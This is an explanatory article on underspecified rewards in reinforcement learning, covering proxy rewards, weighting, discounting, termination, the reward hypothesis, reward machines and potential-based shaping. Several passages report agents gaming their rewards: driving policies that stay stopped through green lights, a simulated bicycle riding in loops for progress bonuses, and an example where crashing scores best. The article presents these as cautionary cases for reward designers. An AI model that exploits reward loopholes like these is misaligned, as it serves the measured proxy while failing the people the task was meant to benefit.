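# Underspecified rewards in real-world reinforcement learning

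## What reinforcement learning assumes and how real systems differ

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to collect higher numbers over time. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, online advertising, public health and language models. Its main attraction is that nobody has to know the right action beforehand, but someone still has to decide which outcomes earn a high number. The rules settle this in chess, but in a hospital or a power grid a designer has to decide, usually by writing a formula, and the formula usually leaves something out. The study of underspecified rewards covers the effects of such omissions and what designers can do about them.

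### A controller that cools a building

A controller that cools an office building might read the room temperatures, the weather and the time every 15 minutes, then set the chiller's power. The controller is the *agent*, the learning system that observes, acts and receives reward. The building and its occupants are the *environment*. The *state* is the building's condition at a given moment, the *action* is the power setting, and the *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions from what it observes, such as "full power above 25 °C, half power above 23 °C". After each step, a formula or program called the *reward function* turns what happened into a single number, the *reward*. A designer might subtract one point for each kilowatt-hour of electricity used and two points for each degree above 24 °C. One run of the system, such as a day of states, actions and outcomes, is a *trajectory*,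 and the sum of its rewards is the *return*.

The agent tries to maximise the return, which can mean accepting a poor reward now. Suppose a hot afternoon is coming. A policy that cools the rooms early uses 4 kilowatt-hours in the first step and 2 in each of the next two, and the rooms stay below 24 °C, so its rewards are −4, −2 and −2. A policy that waits uses nothing in the first step, then 3 kilowatt-hours in each of the next two while the rooms are one degree too warm, so its rewards are 0, −5 and −5. Waiting gets the better reward in the first step, but its return over all three steps is −10, compared with −8 for cooling early.

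Designers often give later rewards less weight. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the two returns become −7.42 for early cooling and −8.55 for waiting. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains discounting as a fixed chance γ that the process continues after each step, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps. For the cooling controller, that is two and a half hours at γ = 0.9 and about a day at γ = 0.99, so choosing γ is part of choosing the agent's objective.

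### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, write it as a tuple of five elements:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. The function $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ leads to state $s_{t+1}$, and $r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier past doesn't help to predict the next state. For the building, the state would have to include the heat stored in the concrete, since a room at 23 °C warms faster if its walls have absorbed heat all morning.

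An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\big], \qquad J(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The policy selects each action from the current state, so $a_t = \pi(s_t)$, and the function $p$ governs which state follows. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the environment. A learning algorithm searches for $\pi^*$ through experience, generally without access to $p$.

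Two assumptions in this formula cause most of the trouble outside the laboratory. The first is that the policy can observe the full state $s_t$. Real systems often can't measure all of it; no building, for example, has a sensor for the heat in its concrete. Gazi and colleagues point out that treating the whole history of observations as the state always restores the Markov property, but that history soon grows too large to use. The second assumption is that the reward $r$ is a fixed part of the problem, like the laws of physics in $p$. The formula does not include what the designer hoped to achieve, so an algorithm can solve the MDP perfectly without achieving it.

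### The true objective and the proxy reward

The *true objective* is what the designer and the people affected want, whether or not anybody has written it down. For the office, it might include comfortable rooms, modest bills, fresh air and a chiller that lasts twenty years. The reward used in training is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the true objective. The proxy above has terms for electricity and temperature, but none for fresh air or for the wear on a compressor that starts and stops forty times a day. It may also mismeasure what it does cover. If the thermometer hangs in a corridor, the agent gets the full temperature reward for a cool corridor, even if the rooms are hot.

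A reward is *underspecified* when it leaves open, or gets wrong, outcomes that matter to the true objective. This is the case if policy A earns at least as much proxy return as policy B even though the people affected would have good reason to prefer B. Omission alone does no harm. The cooling reward also omits the colour of the walls, which the chiller cannot change. The harm begins when the agent's actions affect the missing outcome, and it grows when damaging that outcome saves something the reward does count, as when closing the fresh-air vents on a hot day saves electricity.

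Sensible-looking reward formulas have such gaps. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) offers a set of simulated tasks modelled on practical ones, including a lift that takes office workers to the ground floor at the end of the day. At each step the agent loses a point for every person who is waiting or riding, and it gains a bonus when it delivers its passengers. The lost points add up to the total time people spend waiting and travelling, which is reasonable to minimise. But workers who find the queue full take the stairs, and the agent stops losing points for them. The formula also doesn't distinguish one person waiting twenty steps from twenty people waiting one step each. Neither gap matters much in a benchmark, but both would matter to a tenant who can't use the stairs.

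In the same collection, the reward for operating a dam has five terms. Three express the stated objective of meeting daily water demand while avoiding overflow and shortage. The other two penalize physically impossible releases and releases above demand, and somebody had to choose a weight for each penalty. The reward that trains the agent therefore differs from the stated objective, even though the designers wrote both.

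### Nine difficulties of real systems

By 2019 reinforcement learning had beaten the best human players at several games and had reached comparatively few products. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, then at Google Brain and DeepMind, put this down largely to the distance between experimental set-ups and the "generally poorly defined realities of real-world systems". They named nine challenges:

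1. The agent often has to learn from *offline data*, logs from a time when some other policy controlled the system, as when it replaces a factory's existing controller.
2. The real system yields few samples and yields them slowly; in drug therapy the reward may lie months away.
3. States and actions can have very many dimensions, like the sensors and actuators of a data centre's cooling plant.
4. The agent must never, or hardly ever, break a safety *constraint*, a limit on a cost or event that the designer states separately from the reward, such as a maximum contact force for a robot arm.
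5. The agent works under *partial observability*, the condition in which its observations do not reveal the full state, and the system itself changes: no sensor shows the build-up inside a pipe, and pumps lose efficiency with age.
6. The reward is unspecified, has several objectives or has to take account of risk: a factory wants its robots both fast and frugal with energy, and it wants this of every robot, not of the average one.
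7. Operators want policies they can understand, above all when they have to trace the origin of a failure.
8. The agent must choose its action in real time, which for a recommender system means within milliseconds of a user's request.
9. Sensors, actuators and rewards lag behind events; a recommender system may wait weeks to learn whether a user valued an item.

The paper's sixth challenge draws on experience with product owners, who often "do not have a clear picture of what they want to optimize". Once an agent has learned to improve one metric, the owners discover others that it should have maintained. Much of the work of deployment is therefore formulating the reward. The fourth challenge partly involves the same problem, because operators tend to take safety limits for granted and so never state them. Like a term missing from the reward, an unstated limit has no effect on training.

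*Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world* (Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron, 2021) splits the sixth challenge on the list into one for tasks with several objectives to balance and one for tasks that supply no reward signal. Neither category fits the most common practical case well, in which a reward exists and looks complete but omits something.

### What a simulator takes away

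A simulator removes most of these difficulties. Each run takes few resources, and thousands can run in parallel. The program stores every variable of the simulated world, so the researcher can give the agent as many of them as they like. A simulated robot that falls over does no damage, and the next trajectory starts with the robot back on its feet. Salaorni and colleagues call standard simulators "artificial playgrounds" with endless samples and harmless exploration.

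Some successes rest on exactly these conditions. Gazi and colleagues discuss the agent that beat champion human drivers at Gran Turismo, a realistic racing game. It learned entirely in simulation and then raced as a fixed policy in the same simulated world, where neither the physics nor the definition of reward changed much between races. They contrast this with phone applications that learn when to send people health prompts. These applications experiment on real people, and a person who receives too many badly timed messages may delete the application, which ends the learning.

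When a simulator stands in for a physical machine, its errors matter too. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy's cost on the real system can exceed its cost in simulation by an amount that depends on the mismatch between the two systems. A walking robot can therefore respect every limit in simulation and still break one in the real world.

The simulator also supplies the reward, and this convenience is the easiest to overlook. A benchmark's author writes the reward formula in advance, and researchers agree to treat a high score as success. Researchers can add noise to imitate a bad sensor or a buffer to imitate a slow valve, but they have no comparable setting for things the author forgot to include in the reward.

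### The test suite of 2020

A year after the list appeared, its three authors and other researchers turned most of it into experiments. Their Real-World RL suite adds adjustable disturbances to simulated bodies from DeepMind's Control Suite, a widely used set of control tasks. Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold (2020), in *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges*, presented it as a way to test algorithms without slow and expensive trials on real equipment. It covers eight of the nine challenges. They left out explainability as too hard to define and warned that moving from simulation to real use would bring further problems.

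Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested two algorithms that ranked among the best on these tasks at the time. D4PG trains one neural network to predict the return of an action and a second to choose actions with high predicted returns. DMPO trains its policy to reproduce actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well. Each algorithm learned four tasks: swinging up a pole hinged to a moving cart, and walking with a two-legged body, a four-legged body and a humanoid. The researchers ran training for 30,000 episodes (trajectories of limited length) and repeated it with five random seeds.

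They first tested disturbances such as delayed rewards, breaches of constraints and faulty sensors one at a time, then combined them at three levels. In the "easy" combination, actions and observations arrive 3 steps late and rewards 10 steps late. Actions and observations also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At each step, a sensor has a 1% chance of sticking at its last value and a 1% chance of dropping out, in each case for one step. The observations include ten extra variables that carry no information, and one physical property of the body, such as the length of the pole, varies between episodes. The scores below, out of 1,000, are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

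| Task | Algorithm | Undisturbed | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | D4PG | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Cart-pole | DMPO | 859 | 464 | 156 | 138 |
| Two-legged walker | D4PG | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Two-legged walker | DMPO | 978 | 474 | 65 | 63 |
| Four-legged walker | D4PG | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Four-legged walker | DMPO | 998 | 568 | 180 | 145 |
| Humanoid | D4PG | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
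| Humanoid | DMPO | 788 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The researchers chose the easy settings because each one alone left the algorithms close to their best scores. Together they cut D4PG's score by almost half on the cart-pole and by nearly nine-tenths on the humanoid, and DMPO's humanoid no longer walked at all. The delays may partly explain this. The agent sees the body as it was three steps ago, and its action takes effect three steps later, so every correction is based on a posture that is six steps old. A four-legged body tolerates this far better than a humanoid does because it is hard to tip over.

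These scores are from 2020. The researchers tuned both algorithms on the undisturbed tasks and described them as naive learners, because nobody had adapted them to the disturbances. The table therefore shows how badly good standard methods coped, not the limit of what reinforcement learning can do.

Later work improved on part of this. In *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) let an agent explore an undisturbed simulation for two million frames without any reward, so that it learned to predict the effects of its actions. They then gave it 100,000 frames to learn to walk under combined disturbances. With the four-legged body, at the easy and medium levels, it outperformed an agent that had trained from scratch on the disturbed task for ten times as long. The scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020,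 because this agent observed itself through a camera, which removed the sensor faults and the observation delay from the test. The team also did not test the cart-pole or the humanoid, on which the earlier algorithms had done worst.

Other researchers have used parts of the suite. *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) used one safety constraint for each task and varied a physical property of the simulated body. As and colleagues also used the suite to study safety when the simulator is wrong. They then tested two real robots, which stayed within their limits without any training on the hardware. The robot tests are still notable because Garau-Luis and colleagues found in 2021 that most proposed remedies had been tested only in simulation and that few studies combined several challenges.

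*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected 17 algorithms designed to withstand changed conditions and tested them under 273 configurations of disturbances, including delays. On average these algorithms beat the standard ones, but both groups still performed markedly worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict where it would do well.

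For the question of underspecified rewards, the suite has a limitation that no better algorithm can repair, because it takes the base reward of each task as given. To represent the sixth challenge, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mixed that reward with a second one that counts satisfied constraints:

$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\, r_b + \alpha\, r_c$$

Here $r_b$ is the base reward, $r_c$ is the number of constraints satisfied at that step, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula is a fair model of an owner balancing two known goals, but an owner who has not yet noticed the second goal cannot specify $r_c$. The combined benchmark omits both this mixture and the safety constraints, so its scores measure only how much base reward an agent collects under difficult conditions. An equivalent test of the cooling controller would measure whether it can hold the corridor thermometer at 24 °C despite slow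 valves and a faulty sensor, but would ignore the temperature in the meeting rooms.

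## Writing down the outcomes the system should achieve

Benchmarks come with a base reward, but the designer of a real system has to write one. Before writing a formula, it helps to list the outcomes that matter and the people affected. Even for a task as familiar as driving, these lists can be long. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) include among the outcomes progress to the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. The people affected include passengers, taxi firms, manufacturers and regulators, as well as pedestrians, cyclists and residents who never chose to ride. Their interests carry different weight in different places, so a reward that suits one city may be wrong for another. An engineer seldom knows all this alone,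 and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) describes practical reward design as joint work between engineers and experts in the relevant field.

People tend to describe a task through tactics, such as avoiding traffic. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) have the designer ask why each one matters, and keep asking until the answers are ends in themselves. The designer then looks for something measurable to represent each end.

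| Initial objective | Underlying objective | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic and construction | Less time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, save fuel | Lower cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Fewer collisions | Peak acceleration, or its rate of change |
| Drive smoothly | Less discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

Peak acceleration is a weak proxy for collisions. A car moving at walking pace can knock over a pedestrian with very little acceleration, while an emergency stop that prevents a collision produces a lot. Where an agent could exploit a measurement, Shi and Knox advise using several for the same outcome, chosen so that the agent can satisfy them all only by behaving close to the way its designers want.

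### Scoring the trip before the step

A reward function scores single steps, but people judge whole trips more easily. Knox and colleagues therefore reason mainly about a score $G(\tau)$ for a complete trajectory τ. The designer settles that score first and then looks for step rewards that add up to it:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Trip time is easy to express as a reward. A reward of −1 for every second until arrival adds up to the negative of the trip's duration in seconds, so the fastest trip earns the highest return. A reward of +1 for every move towards the destination adds up to the number of such moves, so an agent can collect it forever by repeatedly backing away and approaching again.

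Experts make this mistake too. *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a set of lecture slides by Knox, describes a study in which experts wrote a reward for a simulated creature that needs food and water. Most of them (83%) simply ranked the states by how desirable they looked, for instance assigning 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 to being both. When food and water were far apart, the rewards written by 53% of the experts failed to encode the task.

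Even progress is hard to score. One measure is the fraction of the route completed, which adds up to 1 over a successful trip. Suppose one taxi service always drops its passengers exactly halfway, while another completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Both average 0.5, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second for their own commutes. Rewarding only arrival favours the second service, but it scores a drop-off fifty metres short of the door the same as one on the hard shoulder of a motorway.

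Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost hours and sometimes prison, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. Passenger comfort is also hard to measure. Late braking may frighten a passenger even when it is safe, and a survey after the ride relies on biased self-report. Knox and colleagues suggest that repeat use of the service might be a better measure, although that information arrives much later.

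### Rewarding outcomes and not methods

Knox and colleagues summarize the advice of two standard textbooks as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A reward for a particular method applies even in circumstances where that method is a bad choice. For example, one published driving reward penalizes lane changes, which discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 driving papers and found that 13 clearly rewarded methods, usually as a form of reward shaping, which adds reward to guide learning.

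In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) observed such a reward fail in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Roach, an earlier system, earns reward at every step for matching a target speed set by a hand-written rule. At a red light the target is zero, so a stationary car receives the full reward. CARLA's lights have long red phases and short green ones, and some policies learned to stay stopped through the green and wait for the next red.

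Their replacement rewards the share of the route completed:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod p_t - T$$

Here $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route covered in the current step. Each factor $p_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and drops below 1 for a lesser violation such as speeding. A major infraction ends the run, and the terminal penalty $T$ is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. Route completion is worth only 100 points per trip, so waiting earns nothing. The formula still has the halfway problem, because a car that stops halfway keeps half the points.

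Rewarding outcomes makes learning harder. The team compared the two rewards by driving score, which combines route completion with deductions for infractions. When the algorithm averaged each update over 256 recorded steps, Roach's reward scored 34 and the simple one 21. With 1,024 steps, Roach's reward fell to 2 and the simple one rose to 38. The simple reward later reached 64 after training on 300 million steps, with updates averaged over even more steps. A designer with little data may therefore have good reason to add hints, as long as they stay separate from the statement of the goal.

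How much harm a small reward for a method can do depends on the environment. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a world with three states: an ordinary state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds one time in a hundred. Cycling through all three states then earns about 0.97 per step on average. If the designer instead assigns the stepping stone a reward of 5, a twentieth of the goal's value, the full cycle earns about 1.03 per step under this proxy, while staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and receives a true reward of −1 at every step. The theorem covers only this small world, but it is common for a task to have a goal that the agent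 can reach only rarely and a useful intermediate state where it can linger.

### Missing outcomes and outcomes counted twice

Training does not steer an agent toward or away from an outcome that the reward omits, unless that outcome affects something the reward includes. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The map does not distinguish stop signs from the far more common yield signs, so they deliberately set no penalty for crossing the line at either sign. They then tested the policy in CARLA, where the benchmark counts every failure to stop at a stop sign, and watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to yield to. In another 24%, it did yield, but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it drove on and created a dangerous situation.

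The reward penalized collisions but not running stop signs, so the policy learned to stop mainly where stopping prevented a collision, which is roughly what a yield sign requires. A stop sign also requires stopping when the road is empty, and nothing in the reward encouraged that.

Counting an outcome twice distorts the objective in the opposite direction. Suppose a reward has one term for all collision damage and another for repairs to the agent's car. A dent that costs 5,000 to repair then counts as 10,000 on the agent's car but 5,000 on someone else's. To spare its own car, the agent would accept up to twice as much damage to other people's property. Knox and colleagues recommend splitting the collision term into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and repairs to the car, and counting the repairs only once.

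Shi and Knox automate the removal of duplicates. The designer draws arrows from causes to effects among the candidate measurements and assigns each measurement a cost. A measurement doesn't need its own reward term if the chosen terms already cover all its direct causes, and a standard network-flow algorithm finds the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything of interest. This can conflict with the rule about outcomes, because replacing effects with their causes can mean rewarding methods instead. For example, hard braking causes discomfort and is easy to measure, but a penalty on it applies even when the passenger would welcome it.

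### Weights as exchange rates

Most designers combine the outcomes as a weighted sum, in which each weight acts as a price. Take a heating controller with the reward

$$R = -\text{cost} - w \times \text{discomfort}$$

Heating for an hour costs 6, and switching off causes 3 units of discomfort. With a weight of w on discomfort, the agent compares −6 with −3w, so it heats only if w is greater than 2. Raising w from 1.9 to 2.1 therefore keeps the occupants warm instead of leaving them cold, although neither number looks like a decision about whether to heat. If someone rescales discomfort from a 10-point to a 100-point scale without changing w, comfort becomes ten times as important.

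Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money, which makes the exchange rates between outcomes explicit. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so reducing the risk of death on a trip by one in a million is worth $11.60. Where no price exists, Shi and Knox ask people to choose between invented trajectories. If an occupant would rather pay $6 than bear 3 units of discomfort, the weight on discomfort is at least $2 per unit, and each further answer narrows the range. The number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of terms in the reward. But this guarantee requires consistent answers, because a single mistake can permanently exclude the right weights.

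A weighted sum also lets a good result on one outcome make up for a bad result on another. If success means arriving and not hitting anyone, no amount of punctuality should make up for a collision, and no choice of weights can express that requirement exactly. Jaeger and colleagues' formula partly avoids this problem by multiplying, so a violation reduces the value of the progress made during it.

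### Discount, time step and termination

The same reward formula can describe different goals depending on the discount factor, the time step and the conditions for ending a run, which are often treated as technical details. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten driving papers and found that only one fully reported all three settings along with its reward.

At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 steps, which is 100 seconds if a step lasts one second and 1,000 seconds if it lasts ten. Self-driving systems often act ten times a second, which makes the horizon 10 seconds. Knox calculates that a reward 23 seconds away then keeps a tenth of its value, and one 46 seconds away keeps a hundredth. Reaching a destination ten minutes away therefore adds almost nothing to the agent's objective. If a designer lengthens the step from one second to ten, keeping the same horizon in seconds requires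 lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. A per-step penalty also needs adjusting, because it is applied a tenth as often.

The discount factor γ can reverse a preference. If one loop gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 2 a step later, the first is better when γ is below 0.5 and the second is better when γ is above 0.5. Knox recommends not discounting the objective of a task that has a natural end. The learning algorithm may still discount internally for stability, but the designer should then judge the policy by its undiscounted return.

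The rules for ending a run matter just as much. Suppose a car loses 1 point per step, needs 100 more steps to reach a goal worth 10, and loses 50 if it crashes, which ends the run. Ignoring discounting, crashing at once scores −50 and driving on scores −100 + 10 = −90, so the best policy is to crash. The designer did not intend to reward crashes, but crashing ends the run and so avoids the remaining step penalties.

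Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change which behavior is best if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but here their lengths differ. With 1 added per step, driving scores 0 and arrival scores 10, so the car drives. With 2 added, each step scores 1, and the car does best to stay on the road and never arrive. For the same reason, Jaeger and colleagues can punish their agent by ending a run early. The agent earns points for continuing, so it misses out on those points when the run stops.

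### The reward hypothesis

Even with a complete list, agreed weights and a sensible horizon, it is not obvious that one number per step can express every goal. The *reward hypothesis*, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward, holds that it can: any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, where a history records everything observed and done. A *Markov reward*, one that depends only on the latest step, can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

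1. *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, but "these cannot be compared" is not.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
4. *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
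5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: putting the same step before A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which may depend on that step.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that the first four axioms guarantee a score for each whole history. The fifth makes it possible to divide that score into steps:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

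Here $u$ is the score, and $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ added at the front. The discount $\gamma(t)$ is derived from the preference, and a value of 0 marks the end of a run. Discounting and termination are therefore part of the goal in this theory too.

Ordinary goals can break the axioms. Suppose a taxi firm wants the shortest trips possible with at most one hard stop per trip on average. Policy A takes 30 minutes with one hard stop, B takes 20 minutes with two, and C takes 40 minutes with none. The firm prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. Now suppose it uses C for half its trips. Using A for the other half gives an average of 35 minutes and half a hard stop, while using B gives 30 minutes and one hard stop. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the firm prefers the faster one, with B. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

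Completeness is also open to doubt. Someone may sincerely refuse to say how many minutes of delay would balance a cyclist's broken leg. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose parts cannot be compared or measured on one scale. An engineer who assigns a weight to the broken leg is therefore taking a position on a moral question.

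### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways to state a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that, for each, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one such task, a robot on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. The state is the robot's position, and the four acceptable policies are always north, always south, always east and always west.

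If a reward makes "always north" and "always east" both optimal, then north and east are equally good moves in every cell, and a robot that zigzags between them is also optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that any policy that mixes the actions of optimal policies is also optimal. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

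Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward matched each set. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a finite environment with known dynamics. Finally, they proved that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

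### Memory, reward machines and separate objectives

The zigzag problem disappears if the state includes the direction of the robot's first move, because the reward can then penalize any move in a different direction. Memory also helps an agent act on some attitudes to risk. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the goal strongly penalizes variation in the total, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do only if it remembers the first number.

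Remembering everything is impractical, so the designer has to decide what to keep. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced the *reward machine*, a small diagram of stages that makes this choice explicit. Events move the machine from one stage to another, and the stage determines which events earn reward. A taxi might have the stages "empty", "carrying a passenger" and "finished". Reaching the destination earns 1 in the "carrying a passenger" stage and nothing in the "empty" stage. The agent observes the current stage along with the ordinary state, so the reward again depends only on the latest step. The robot on the grid needs five stages, one for the start and one for each direction. The method depends on detecting events correctly. If the door sensor misses a boarding passenger, the machine stays in "empty" and the whole trip earns nothing.

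Another repair is to keep the objectives separate. The taxi firm can state its hard-stop limit as a constraint alongside the reward. It can also rank its objectives strictly, so that journey time matters only between policies that are equally safe. Such a ranking violates continuity, but Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that an ordered list of rewards can represent it. Optimal policies then keep many convenient properties that they lose under constraints. However, a strict ranking with safety first, taken literally, favours never driving at all.

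Designers can also postpone the choice of weights. *TerraZero* (2026), a driving simulator, varies the weights on goals, collisions, comfort and other reward terms during training and includes them in the policy's input. An operator can then change the car's behaviour by changing the weights, without retraining. This is useful when fuel prices change, but someone still has to choose the weights before the car drives.

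All these repairs help a designer who knows what is wanted but cannot express it. Most failures in real driving rewards occur because the designer did not think of something that mattered. An ordinary Markov reward can penalise rolling through a stop sign, omit a bonus for keeping to the centre of the lane, or include a term for fresh air when cooling an office, if the designer thinks of it. Abel and colleagues' algorithm cannot correct such oversights, because its input is the designer's own list of acceptable policies. If nobody has asked the residents about engine noise at night, the list will include noisy policies, and the algorithm will return a reward that makes them optimal.

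## Making rare and late rewards learnable

An agent can learn almost nothing from a reward that accurately describes the goal. If a car gets 10 for arriving and 0 for everything else, nearly all its early trips score 0, and those trips give it no information about which way to drive. Designers therefore add rewards that guide the agent toward the goal, as in many published driving rewards, but carelessly designed additions change the goal.

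A *sparse reward* is zero on almost every step, so the agent has few successes to learn from. A *delayed reward* arrives long after the actions that caused it, so the agent can't easily tell which ones earned it. The two often occur together, but not always. An office chiller's electricity bill is delayed but reliable, arriving every month and covering nearly 3,000 settings. A robot rewarded for pressing the one working button among a thousand rarely gets a point, but gets it immediately when it succeeds.

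Working out which actions deserve the reward is called *credit assignment*. *π\*0.6* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, gives the example of a robot making espresso. The robot picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle, and this grasp is why it later can't fit the basket into the machine.

### How long blind search takes

Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, each from four options, and one wrong choice ends the attempt. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 4¹⁰ attempts, or roughly once in a million. At one minute per attempt, the first success takes two years on average. A thousand simulated copies running in parallel would need about 17 hours, which is one reason sparse rewards are less of a problem for simulated agents than for real ones. With two options per choice instead of four, a single robot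 would also need about 17 hours.

If the agent learns immediately whether each choice was right, and remembers it, each choice takes 2.5 guesses on average and the whole sequence takes about 25. The exponential growth comes from having to get the whole sequence right before receiving any feedback.

### A bonus that pays for walking in circles

The obvious hint, a bonus for progress, can give an agent more reward for never reaching the goal than for going straight to it. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and lies 20 steps away, each run is limited to 200 steps, and the agent gets 1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for steps away from it. Walking straight there earns 20 in bonuses and 10 for arriving, a total of 30. Stepping back and forth for all 200 steps earns 100, because half the steps lead towards the goal.

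In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in a loop, collecting its progress bonus again and again. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) treats this case as a central dilemma of reward design, because sparse rewards are natural to write but hard to learn from, while agents learn faster from denser rewards but are more likely to exploit them in this way.

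### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which is higher for states that look closer to success. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted change in potential:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

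To see what this does to a whole trajectory, add up the bonuses with the same discounting as the ordinary rewards. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, the second $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and so on. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum collapses like a telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

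Only the potentials of the first and last states remain. If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever a run ends, the last state's term also vanishes, and the shaped return is the original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the walking example, the potential can be minus the distance to the goal, with no discounting. A step towards the goal now adds 1 to the score and a step away subtracts 1, so each back-and-forth pair cancels. Walking straight to the goal still scores 30. Walking back and forth until time runs out scores 20, all of it at the end, when the potential changes from −20 to zero. The difference between the two policies is 10, which is the reward for reaching the goal.

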